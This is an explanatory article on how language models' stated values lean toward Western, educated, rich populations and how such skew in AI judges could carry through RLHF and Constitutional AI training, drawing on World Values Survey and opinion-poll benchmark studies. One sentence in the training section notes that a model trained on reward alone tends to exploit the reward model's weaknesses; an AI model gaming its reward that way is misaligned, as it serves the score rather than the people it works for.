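# WEIRD cultural skew in language models used as AI judges

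## WEIRD populations, value surveys and AI judges

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its initial training on a vast amount of human writing makes it fluent but not reliably helpful or safe, so developers train it further with comparisons. A paid worker or another language model, called an AI judge, picks the better of two responses to the same request, and the model learns to write more like the preferred responses. An AI judge picks the response that better fits a written principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful."

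When researchers give language models questionnaires about values, the answers tend to resemble those of people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies more than those of most of the world. If a panel of Kenyans wrote the principles for training a model and an AI judge with this skew applied them, the trained model might act partly on the panel's values and partly on roughly American ones. However, inferring trained behaviour from survey answers involves several steps, any of which could fail.

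### The origin of the term

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) introduced the acronym WEIRD in *The weirdest people in the world?* to criticize the samples used in psychology. They cited a count of participants in studies published in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. Of these participants, 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and 68% came from the United States alone. Many were undergraduates taking psychology courses. According to the entry on WEIRD in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries still supply over 90% of participants.

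A narrow sample can mislead when people elsewhere respond differently and the people sampled are far from the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues reviewed comparative experiments and argued that both are often true. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equally long lines make them look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, the largest effect among 16 societies, while San foragers of the Kalahari were unaffected by the illusion. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who can accept the split or reject it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers in industrialized societies typically offer 40 to 50%, and responders often reject offers below about 30%. In some of the smallest societies, proposers made low offers and responders accepted them.

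The findings on morality are the most relevant to AI judges. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his co-authors distinguished the ethics of autonomy (justice, rights, harm to others), community (the duties that come with one's role) and divinity (not degrading what is holy in a person). Henrich and colleagues report that college-educated Americans reason almost exclusively within the ethic of autonomy, while Americans without a college education and many people outside the West also draw on the other two.

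Some critics doubted how deep such differences go. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, agreed that the samples are lopsided but suspected that players in the economic games differed in how they understood the situation, not necessarily in their psychology. The same worry applies when researchers give a language model a questionnaire.

The 2010 review that coined the term "WEIRD" set personal values aside, even though people now use the term when discussing them. Psychologists already expected values to differ between societies, and large survey projects had mapped the differences, so the review had no false assumption of universality to correct. The claim that WEIRD populations hold unusual values therefore rests more on those surveys than on the review.

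The five WEIRD traits also do not always occur together. Professors at Kuwait University are highly educated and live in a rich country, yet they score below typical Western adults on Lawrence Kohlberg's scale of moral reasoning, whose top level rests on abstract principles of justice and individual rights. Americans without a college education conform more readily than graduates do, and in this respect are more like East Asian samples. In a game about contributing to a common pot, Chinese students behaved like students in Zurich, while in about half of the industrialized populations that the experimenters sampled, many students paid to punish the most generous players.

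Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich (2020), in *Beyond WEIRD*, argue that the label was a rhetorical device meant to make researchers think about their samples. They reject both the division of humanity into WEIRD and non-WEIRD and the attempt to decode the acronym by measuring each letter. The OECS entry illustrates the problem with the two-way division by noting that cobras, robins and ticks are all non-penguins but have little else in common. Ghai, in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, objects to the division on similar grounds. This matters for language models because a model whose answers look American on average might resemble Americans in general, educated people anywhere, or people who write a lot online, and national averages do not show which.

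### The World Values Survey

Researchers usually measure the values of models against the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started in 1981 and which has since run in more than 120 societies. Its topics include religion, family, gender, trust, politics, work and tolerance. National teams draw representative samples of adults in private households, with an effective size of at least 1,200 in most countries and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones, and translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. The seventh wave (2017–2022) has 97,220 cases from 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. A final update in April 2024 added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave has been under way since January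 2024, and the World Values Survey (2025) plans to cover more than 80 countries.

Researchers place a model on this map by asking it the survey's questions, usually many times, and comparing its average answer with each country's. The result depends partly on how the survey was conducted and how countries are averaged. Most respondents answered an interviewer face to face, but the teams in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States relied on online, postal or telephone questionnaires. People may answer a delicate question differently when they are not face to face with an interviewer, so part of the distance between these countries and the rest could come from the method. A plain mean over countries gives Andorra the same weight as China, and a "world average" that weights countries by population can be very different.

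### From a principle to a trained model

Training on human comparisons is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) still calls it the dominant way of fine-tuning models on people's preferences, and in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) list feedback from AI among its recent extensions. The best-known form of AI feedback is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in December 2022. The "constitution" is a list of principles. Developers can write these themselves or ask members of the public for them, as in the later experiment Collective Constitutional AI.

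Constitutional AI has two phases. In the first, the model criticizes and rewrites its own responses using a list of principles, then trains on the rewritten versions. In the second, the software draws one principle at random from the list and gives the judge a multiple-choice question containing the principle, a request and two responses to it. Developers then read the probability the judge assigns to each option. If it puts 80% on the first response, that figure becomes the preference label, though simpler versions record only the winner. In Anthropic's original set-up, human workers still labelled for helpfulness, and the judge labelled only for harmlessness. The label doesn't record why the judge preferred one response, so a choice based on the principle looks the same as one based on the judge's own taste.

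The labels then train a reward model, often a language model whose last layer developers have swapped for one that puts out a single number. Liu and colleagues describe the standard way of getting from comparisons to numbers, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same request. The chance that A wins depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

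Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and no particular score means that a response is good. The reward model reproduces the ordering in its labels, whatever the source of that ordering. For example, the two responses in each pair might differ only in whether they advise someone to follow their own wishes or defer to their family, and the public behind the principles might be evenly split between them. A judge that chose by coin toss would produce a fitted gap near 0, while one that picked self-direction 73 times in 100 would produce a gap of about 1, the same as if the public had preferred self-direction by that margin. Because a reward model scores features of the text rather than looking up past pairs, it can also favour self-direction in requests that no judge ever saw.

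In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because a model trained on the score alone tends to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. They choose the size of the penalty, which limits how far any preference in the labels, biased or not, can move the final model.

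### Survey skew and label skew

Cultural bias here can mean either survey skew or label skew. Survey skew means that a model's answers to value questions are closer to those of some populations than others. Label skew means that a judge's choices between responses differ systematically, in one cultural direction, from the choices that the people who wrote the principles would make. Either can occur without the other. A model might answer questionnaires like a Dutch graduate and still apply a clear principle as the people who wrote it would. Another might give balanced survey answers yet favour the phrasing and manners of American customer service when it compares two texts.

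Label skew can arise in contested pairs, where the wording of the principle does not settle the choice. For example, a 24-year-old woman might ask what to do about a job abroad that her parents oppose. One response treats the decision as hers and suggests a kind way to tell them. The other suggests bringing an uncle into the conversation and waiting for the parents' blessing. If the principle is to choose the most respectful response, both qualify, and the reader has to decide whether respect is owed first to the woman or to her parents. A reader who reasons within the ethic of autonomy will tend to pick the first response, while one who gives more weight to the ethic of community may well pick the second.

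Skew also has to be measured relative to some group. The obvious choices are the world's population, the public whose input produced the principles, and the users of the final model, and the same judge can be skewed relative to one but not another. A judge with American leanings that applies principles from an American public may have almost no skew relative to that public but a good deal relative to the world. If the resulting model then serves users in Jakarta, its mismatch with them comes from the choice of public, not from the judging.

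The right reference for labels depends on the judge's role, and Coyne distinguishes three roles for human labellers that are useful here. Labellers may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority of their own, like a small legislature, so that their decisions give developers reason to act even when the developers disagree. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone labeller has this authority merely by doing the job. Such authority would require a random or representative group, and probably the developer's consent.

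He is writing about people, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to AI judges, since one language model is not a representative sample of anybody. Where a public has written the principles, the judge's role is to extend or estimate that public's judgment. The right label is then the one that public would have given, so label skew should be measured against it. Coyne links the extension role to tests against labels from the people in charge, which here means having members of that public label the same pairs. High agreement between several AI judges would prove little, because judges that share a skew agree with each other.

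### The argument in five premises

The worry about AI judges can now take the form of an argument:

1. The values that models state lie nearer to those of WEIRD populations than to those of most others.
2. These answers reflect a tendency stable enough to show in other tasks.
3. The tendency shows when models score responses.
4. Written principles leave some cases open, and in those cases the tendency decides.
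5. Labels that it has tilted survive training and alter what the final model does.

If all five hold, a model trained on one public's principles acts partly on another's values.

The first premise had early support. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the WVS and found that its answers were less similar to those of countries culturally further from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. The second premise is less secure, because a model's answer may depend on how the question is asked. The third needs separate evidence, because saying how important religion is in one's life is a different task from choosing between two letters to a grieving friend, and a model could be culturally skewed in one but not the other.

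Unlike the other premises, premises 1 and 2 are also dispensable. If researchers compared a judge's choices with those of the public that wrote its principles and found a consistent gap, they would not need the surveys to prove label skew. Surveys are useful because they take far fewer resources than such a comparison and suggest which direction of skew to look for. But survey skew alone does not harm training. It would not lead to skewed labels if the principles settled every pair, or if the judge's leanings did not affect its scores.

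The word "partly" in the conclusion does not specify how much. Suppose one pair in ten is contested, and the judge chooses differently from the authoring public in a fifth of those. Then 2 labels in 100 differ from the public's choice. If these labels were scattered at random over all topics, the reward model would mostly average them out as noise. But if they all concern family, religion and obedience, and all differ in the same direction, they could determine how the final model talks about those subjects while leaving nearly everything else as the public intended.

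## How close models' answers come to those of different countries

The first premise is that models' stated values are closer to WEIRD ones. To test it, researchers measure cultural distance, which is how much two populations differ in their answers to the same questions. They treat the model as one more population and compute its distance from each country, usually by correlating their answers or comparing their positions on a cultural map.

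Correlation compares the model's average answer to each question with the country's. It is high when the model and the country tend to score high on the same questions and low on the same questions. It ignores differences in overall level. If a country averages 3, 5 and 7 on three questions and the model averages 5, 7 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the model is two points higher on every question.

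A map reduces many questions to two scores, plots the model and each country as points, and measures the straight-line distance from the model to each country. This distance reflects how high or low the answers are, but misses any differences the two scores leave out. Both measures can make a model's answers look closer to a country's than they are.

### *Which Humans?*

The early study by Atari and colleagues used mainly correlation. They asked a GPT model the questions from WVS wave 7. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on evaluating generative AI, identifies the model as GPT-3.5. Atari's team sampled 1,000 responses to each question, about as many as a national survey collects. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables to compare with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

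When the nations and GPT were grouped by the overall similarity of their answers, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, and then to a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. The pattern was similar in separate sets of questions on happiness, trust, economics and politics, and GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations in its political attitudes.

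In their main analysis, Atari and colleagues correlated GPT's answers with each nation's averages across all the variables, which gave every nation a score for likeness to GPT. They then compared these scores with Muthukrishna and colleagues' published scale of each nation's cultural distance from the United States, which produced the correlation of −0.70 mentioned earlier. This distance accounts for about half of the variation in likeness to GPT (0.70² = 0.49). The result held when they used ranks instead of raw values and when they allowed for neighbouring countries resembling each other.

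People in more developed countries also gave answers more like GPT's. A country's similarity to GPT correlated at 0.85 with both the United Nations' Human Development Index and the logarithm of GDP per person, and at 0.69 with the share of people online. The two correlations of 0.85 are stronger than the correlation with distance from the United States, which suggests that "American" may not be the best description of GPT's answers.

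Two further tasks tested something other than opinions. In one, the triad task, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two belong together. Pairing hair with beard groups things by kind, while pairing hair with shampoo groups them by use. WEIRD people tend to group by kind. Over 1,100 runs with 20 triads, GPT paired words most like people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland, out of 31 human populations. Almost all the human data came from visitors to a psychology website, so this comparison is weaker than the one with the WVS's representative samples.

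The other task asked GPT for ten ways an average person might complete the sentence "I am…". People in WEIRD societies tend to name personal traits, while people elsewhere more often name roles and family ties. GPT's answers were mostly personal traits. This result shows how GPT pictures other people, not what values it states as its own. It may therefore be the more relevant result for an AI judge, which has to estimate what the public behind a principle would have chosen.

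### Why the nearest population can still be far away

Atari and colleagues also found that GPT was an outlier relative to every human population. They used principal component analysis, which combines questions whose answers vary together into a few composite scores, called components, and ranks them by how much of the variation they capture. GPT was close to the WEIRD countries on the first two components, which captured 34.3% of the variation, but it was separate from all the nations in the data on the third and fourth.

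The two findings are compatible, because the country closest to a model can still be far from it. Suppose that people in one country rate the acceptability of divorce at 2 on a ten-point scale, Americans rate it at 6 and a model rates it at 9.8. The model is closest to the Americans, and its distance from each country grows with that country's distance from the United States. Yet it is 3.8 points from the Americans, almost as far as they are from the other country (4 points). Describing the model as closest to WEIRD people is therefore correct, but it doesn't mean that the model answers like them.

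Atari and colleagues note that training models not to produce harmful text could make them less like any human group, since people do say hateful and offensive things. Societies also differ in what they count as offensive.

If an AI judge is an outlier, its labels could differ from Americans' choices even if the American public had written its principles, and American survey averages would be a poor guide to the direction of that difference.

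### Default answers on the cultural map

The best-known map of values is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which include gender equality, environmental protection and tolerance of diversity. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular values.

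Ten survey questions fix a country's place on the map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable, plus two short indices of political priorities and of personal autonomy. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, which the journal *PNAS Nexus* published in 2024, rebuilt the map from surveys of 107 countries and territories between 2005 and 2022. Principal component analysis again supplies the two scores, and together they capture 39% of the variation in people's answers. The distance between a model m and a country c is then

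d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

where x is the position on the survival–self-expression axis and y the position on the traditional–secular one.

Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models, released between May 2020 and May 2024, the ten questions after telling each model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For all but the oldest model, they also used nine variants of this sentence, with wording such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results. No prompt mentioned a country, so the answers count as the models' defaults.

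| Model | Mean distance from the 107 countries | Nearest country | Farthest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) |

GPT-3, the oldest of the five, had a mean distance of 2.39, so four years of new models brought no overall reduction. All five models' answers were well toward the self-expression end of the scale, which reflects tolerance, trust and individual freedom. Their answers were less consistent on secularism. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4-turbo gave more traditional ones, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average.

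A model's mean distance largely reflects how unusual its position on the map is. GPT-3.5-turbo had the largest mean distance of the five models, even though it was almost at Sweden's position. Sweden is far from most countries on the map, so a model that matched the average Swede exactly would have had a mean distance above 3. GPT-4 had a smaller mean distance than GPT-3.5-turbo but was not very close to any country.

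GPT-4o's position beside Finland is compatible with the finding in *Which Humans?* that GPT is unlike any human population. GPT's outlying answers in that paper appeared on the third and fourth components, which a two-axis map doesn't show. Two populations can share a point on the map and still answer much of the questionnaire differently.

Tao and colleagues could not say what causes the skew. They suggest the English prompts, the make-up of the training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. (Country prompting brought the models closer to most countries, though not all the way.)

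### Western, rich or simply odd

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues attribute to Boelaert and co-authors the view that models answer in idiosyncratic ways that match no population. If this fully explained models' answers, the distance between a model's answers and a country's should be unrelated to how WEIRD the country is.

Qi and colleagues looked for such a relationship in a paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. They asked GPT-3.5 Instruct 47 WVS questions on social values and compared its answers with those of people in 64 countries and territories. To find out which letters of WEIRD predict the skew, they also scored each country on each letter, using a binary code for Western, mean years of schooling, an index of industrial performance, national income per person and ratings of political rights. They acknowledge Henrich's objection to taking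 the acronym apart and do not claim that the letters have theoretical standing.

Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, compares whole distributions of answers, not just averages. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps they move. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 and half answer 3, while a model always answers 2. The averages match, but every answer has to move one step, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the largest possible distance makes questions with different numbers of options comparable.

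All five scores predicted closeness to the model's default answers. Because rich countries also tend to be educated, industrialized and democratic, Qi and colleagues then entered the five together in a regression. Only income (standardized coefficient −0.47, p = 0.004) and being Western (−0.32, p = 0.047, barely under the usual threshold) still predicted closeness. The negative coefficients mean that distance shrinks as the score rises. The regression pooled default answers with country-prompted ones, so it does not isolate the defaults, but its result is consistent with the strong correlations with development in *Which Humans?*.

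The result is evidence that the model's answers are not purely idiosyncratic. It does not show that the model answers like people in rich countries, because a model can answer oddly and still be closer to some countries than to others. In the earlier example about divorce, the distances would follow the WEIRD gradient perfectly. The best account combines the two views: models answer in peculiar ways that leave them farther from poor and non-Western countries than from rich Western ones.

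Qi and colleagues also report that the model represents East Asia and Russia relatively well. But this finding comes from prompts that named a country, so it is only weak evidence of whom the model resembles when the prompt names none. They chose an older model because newer ones such as GPT-4 refused more questions and put nearly all their probability on one option, which makes their answers hard to compare with those of a divided public.

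### Models built outside the United States

If the skew came from the values of American developers, models built elsewhere should show less of it, or give answers closer to those of their own countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared Gemma3-12B from the United States, Bielik-11B from Poland and Qwen3-4B from China. They used one WVS question, "How important is God in your life?", answered from 1 to 10. Every prompt described a persona by country, sex, age and education, so the study did not collect the models' default answers. Each model answered 100 times for each of 63 personas. Wave 7 did not include Poland, so they used Slovakia instead. The table gives the mean Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and those of survey respondents who matched the personas, on a scale from 0 to 1.

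| Model | Chinese personas | Slovak personas | American personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik-11B (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
| Gemma3-12B (United States) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that no model favours its home country. Qwen, for example, did worst on Chinese personas. More than half of Chinese respondents answered 1, and the Chinese average was 2.8, but Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 whatever the persona.

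The distance of 0.199 reported for Gemma on Chinese personas is hard to accept, because Czolgowski and Iyasele also write that Gemma answered about 7 for nearly every persona, including the Chinese ones. A constant 7 against an average of 2.8 would give a distance of about 0.47. If the description is right and the reported distance is wrong, Gemma did best on Americans and the claim fails for one of the three models. The result for Qwen does not depend on Gemma's figure.

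A single question about God is also a poor measure of culture, since religious belief doesn't divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. Americans average 6.7, far above the Chinese. A model that overstates the importance of God in China therefore errs in the opposite direction from what a secular Western skew would predict. Qwen was also about a third the size of the other two models, which might explain some of its errors.

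In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated the map exercise with twelve models, using their default answers to all ten questions. Four of the models were developed in China, and one, AceGPT, was trained further on Arabic text. Ten models gave enough answers to place on the map, and all ten were on the self-expression side. Among the Chinese models, the three Qwen2.5 models had horizontal positions between 1.81 and 3.38, and Yi-6B was at 3.28, near GPT-4o at 3.66.

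Several models' answers put them in parts of the map where there are few or no people, so "Western" describes the direction of their skew but not their position. The two smallest Qwen models gave such secular answers that they were above the top edge of the plotted map. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 on the horizontal axis, more than two units beyond GPT-4o, which Tao and colleagues had found next to Finland.

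The two unplaced models were left out because Llama3.1-8B refused to answer questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT refused those on national pride. These questions are among those on which countries differ most, so the exclusions are connected to values. AceGPT was also the only model aimed at Arabic speakers, so without it the comparison could not test whether training a model for Arabic speakers moves its answers closer to those of Arab publics.

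A developer's nationality thus seems to explain little of the skew. The training text could still contribute, because models built in China or Europe may learn from much of the same English writing as American ones. The language of the questions could also contribute, since all twelve models were asked in English.

### Questions in other languages

A model might answer more like Indonesians when asked in Indonesian, since it learned the language largely from what Indonesians wrote. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli tested this with GPT-4o-mini in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (2026). They took 13 items from the World Values Survey (WVS) and its European counterpart that ask how justifiable an action is, such as cheating on taxes, divorce or political violence, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model answered each item ten times in every language the surveys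 had used. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by how widely each language is used there, so the model's "Swiss" profile is about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

The language affected the model's answers, but mostly not in ways that matched the differences between the populations. Languages that produced similar answers did not belong to the same families. The model's answers still matched surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. The gaps between WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were smaller in the model's answers than in reality, while gaps within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

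Most of this compression came from homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex. Public opinion on these topics differs widely between countries, but the model's answers in all languages clustered around the level typical of WEIRD countries. One passage of the paper describes the model as more restrictive on these topics than non-WEIRD publics. That conflicts with the paper's discussion, which describes WEIRD publics as more accepting and the model as moving toward them. It also conflicts with the paper's results. The paper subtracts the model's score from the public's, so the negative differences it reports mean the model is more accepting.

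On some other topics, the model's answers departed from those of Western and non-Western populations alike, which is not a WEIRD skew. They were harsher on tax cheating, bribery and fare-dodging than the answers of nearly every public, Western ones included. On political violence, which people almost everywhere reject, the model's answers were more permissive than people's, and they varied more between languages than people's answers do between countries.

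The study's design limits how much difference between countries could have appeared. Argentina, Bolivia and Mexico all ran the survey only in Spanish, so the model has one profile for all three. More than half of the Nigerian questionnaires and 86% of the Kenyan ones were in English, so the model's "Kenyan" answers are mostly its English answers. The study shows that language does not work as a substitute for nationality, and it would be hard for language to do so where many countries share one.

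In an earlier test that Czolgowski and Iyasele summarize, Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked seven models World Values Survey questions in eight languages. Using the target country's language brought the models' answers somewhat closer to that country's, but the gain was small compared with the advantage Western countries already had.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

It is harder to tell whether the skew has shrunk in current models, because much of the recent work still tests older ones. Nguyen and Ahmad ran their queries between May and July 2026, but only one of their twelve models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was new. The ten models they could place had an average position of (2.97, 0.59), which was 0.39 units from the GPT position in the earlier study by Tao and colleagues. This confirms the earlier finding for a wider range of developers but provides little evidence on whether the skew has shrunk.

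Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at (1.28, 0.39) on Nguyen and Ahmad's map. Because of how they built the map, the average of its 88 countries is at about (0.38, −0.01), so Claude was roughly 1 unit from the average and GPT-4o was 3.3 units from it. This could reflect a weaker skew, but it could equally reflect a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, since the comparison included no older Claude model. The two models are also about 2.4 units apart, which is as far as another model in the panel moved when only the tone of the prompt changed.

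*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) also places models' default answers in the West. When models answered as a "typical person", their responses fell in the map's Catholic European zone and varied much less than real people's answers. A model's average answer can therefore fall within a European region even though its responses lack the disagreement found among people in any European country.

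*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited the most current models, GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, using their advice on ten personal dilemmas instead of questionnaires. It covered ten countries and seven languages, and scored 840 responses against WVS data for how far they favoured the individual over the group. All three models leaned toward the individual, by 0.76 points on average. The lean was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Gemini leaned less than GPT-5.4 and Claude, which were nearly equal. Because the audit varied the user's stated country and language, the average does not cleanly measure the models' default answers, and it cannot be compared with distances on the map.

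Using the local language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but didn't change GPT-5.4's. Japan was the only country where the models' answers were less individualist than the public's, apparently because they reflected an outdated stereotype of Japan rather than what Japanese people now say in surveys.

These results give no sign that the skew has disappeared, and it did not decline steadily across the older series from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The results do show that the size of the skew depends heavily on the topic. In the audit, models leaned most toward the individual in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles, and the lean reversed in dilemmas about authority at work.

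## Opinion-poll benchmarks and the social groups models resemble

National averages do not show which people within a country a model resembles. Two benchmarks from 2023 allow a closer look by turning existing opinion polls into multiple-choice tests for models. GlobalOpinionQA compares models with the publics of different countries, and OpinionQA compares them with social groups inside the United States.

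### Measuring representativeness

When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability. Researchers can treat these probabilities as shares of answers and compare them with the percentage of people in a group who chose each option. Representativeness is the similarity between the two, averaged over many questions.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, the paper that introduced OpinionQA, define the similarity on one question as

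1 − W / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, the measure that Qi and colleagues also used. W is largest, at N − 1, when all of the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all of the group's are at the other. The score therefore runs from 0 to 1.

If the options have an order, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all", W is the sum of the gaps between the model's running totals and the group's. Suppose a model's shares are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and a group's are (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05). Over the first three options, the running totals are 0.7, 0.9 and 1 for the model and 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95 for the group. The gaps are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, so W is 0.35 and the score is 1 − 0.35/3 = 0.88. For a second group with shares of (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the gaps are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so W is 1.6 and the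 score is 0.47.

The score also depends on how spread out the answers are. A model that always gave the first group's most popular answer would score 0.75 against that group, and so would a model that chose among the four options at random. The random model would score 0.83 against the second group. A fairly high score, or a small difference between two groups, can therefore arise without any shared opinion.

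### GlobalOpinionQA and differences between countries

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,556 questions. Of these, 2,203 came from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should put citizens before immigrants when jobs are scarce.

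Their similarity score, 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, measures how much two distributions overlap, regardless of the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "agree strongly", a model that always answered "agree" would score as badly as one that always answered "disagree strongly". Scores from the two benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

The team tested a single Anthropic model, whose default answers were most similar to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's answers resembled American opinion even though Anthropic had trained it with Constitutional AI, using some principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The study included no version of the model without these principles, so it is unknown whether they reduced the resemblance. Possible causes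 of the resemblance include the training text, which was mostly in English, and the human feedback, since most of the people who supplied it were North American.

On some questions, the model's answers were far from those of every public surveyed. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans, 48.7% of Turks and 83.1% of Russians chose it. About 31% of both Americans and Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, an answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.8%.

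Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the answers resembled. They did not test a base model, which has only learned to predict text.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared base models with their trained versions, using nine open models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They used the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that were answered in all of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. Every training procedure they evaluated increased the models' agreement with Americans relative to their agreement with people in China, Jordan and Nigeria. There was little change relative to Brazil, Germany and Australia. The measure subtracts agreement with another country from agreement with the United States, so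 it would also rise if agreement with Americans stayed the same and agreement with Nigerians fell.

Three of the four finished chat models in that study learned from GPT-4's preference labels, and the fourth learned from human ones. The shift toward American opinion appeared with both kinds of labels. It cannot be attributed to the judges alone, because the models were first trained on example responses.

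Later work with newer models has had similar results. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that DeepSeek-R1 matched the six countries at the top of their ranking about equally well, even though those countries differed somewhat from one another. They conclude that the model's answers reflect an average of these countries rather than the opinion of any one of them. Although DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, China was among the bottom six countries in the ranking.

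*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) used 94 value questions from GlobalOpinionQA to compare Indian and American opinion. None of the models leaned significantly toward India, and three models designed for Indian languages leaned significantly toward the United States. One of the three, Sarvam-M, had come closest to India on the cultural map, which uses ten survey questions. But on the 94 opinion questions it leaned 22% of the way from neutral toward the United States, further than the French model its developers built it on.

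### OpinionQA and differences within the United States

OpinionQA contains 1,498 questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and family life, taken from 15 Pew polls of Americans between 2017 and 2021. Santurkar and colleagues compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the American public and 60 groups within it. They excluded refusals from the scoring.

All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as similar to the public as Democrats and Republicans are to each other on climate change.

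The base models, including davinci, gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and less education. Several of OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, such as text-davinci-003, were instead closest to people with higher incomes and more education.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | −0.117 |
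| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 | −0.059 |
| Family income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | −0.095 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | −0.072 |
| Attends religious services more than once a week | 0.784 | 0.689 | −0.095 |
| Never attends religious services | 0.782 | 0.700 | −0.082 |

The model text-davinci-003 was further than davinci from every group in the table, although people often summarize this result by saying that human feedback moved models toward educated and wealthy Americans. Similarity fell about half as much for postgraduates as for people who had not finished high school, so the order reversed.

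Much of the general drop probably comes from how concentrated the newer model's answers were. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, which no group of Democrats would do. The formula favours spread-out answers over concentrated ones, as the earlier example of the random model showed. That may also be why ada, a base model with only 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had the highest score of all nine models with every education and income group. The reversal between groups could come partly from the more concentrated answers and partly from a change in the opinions themselves.

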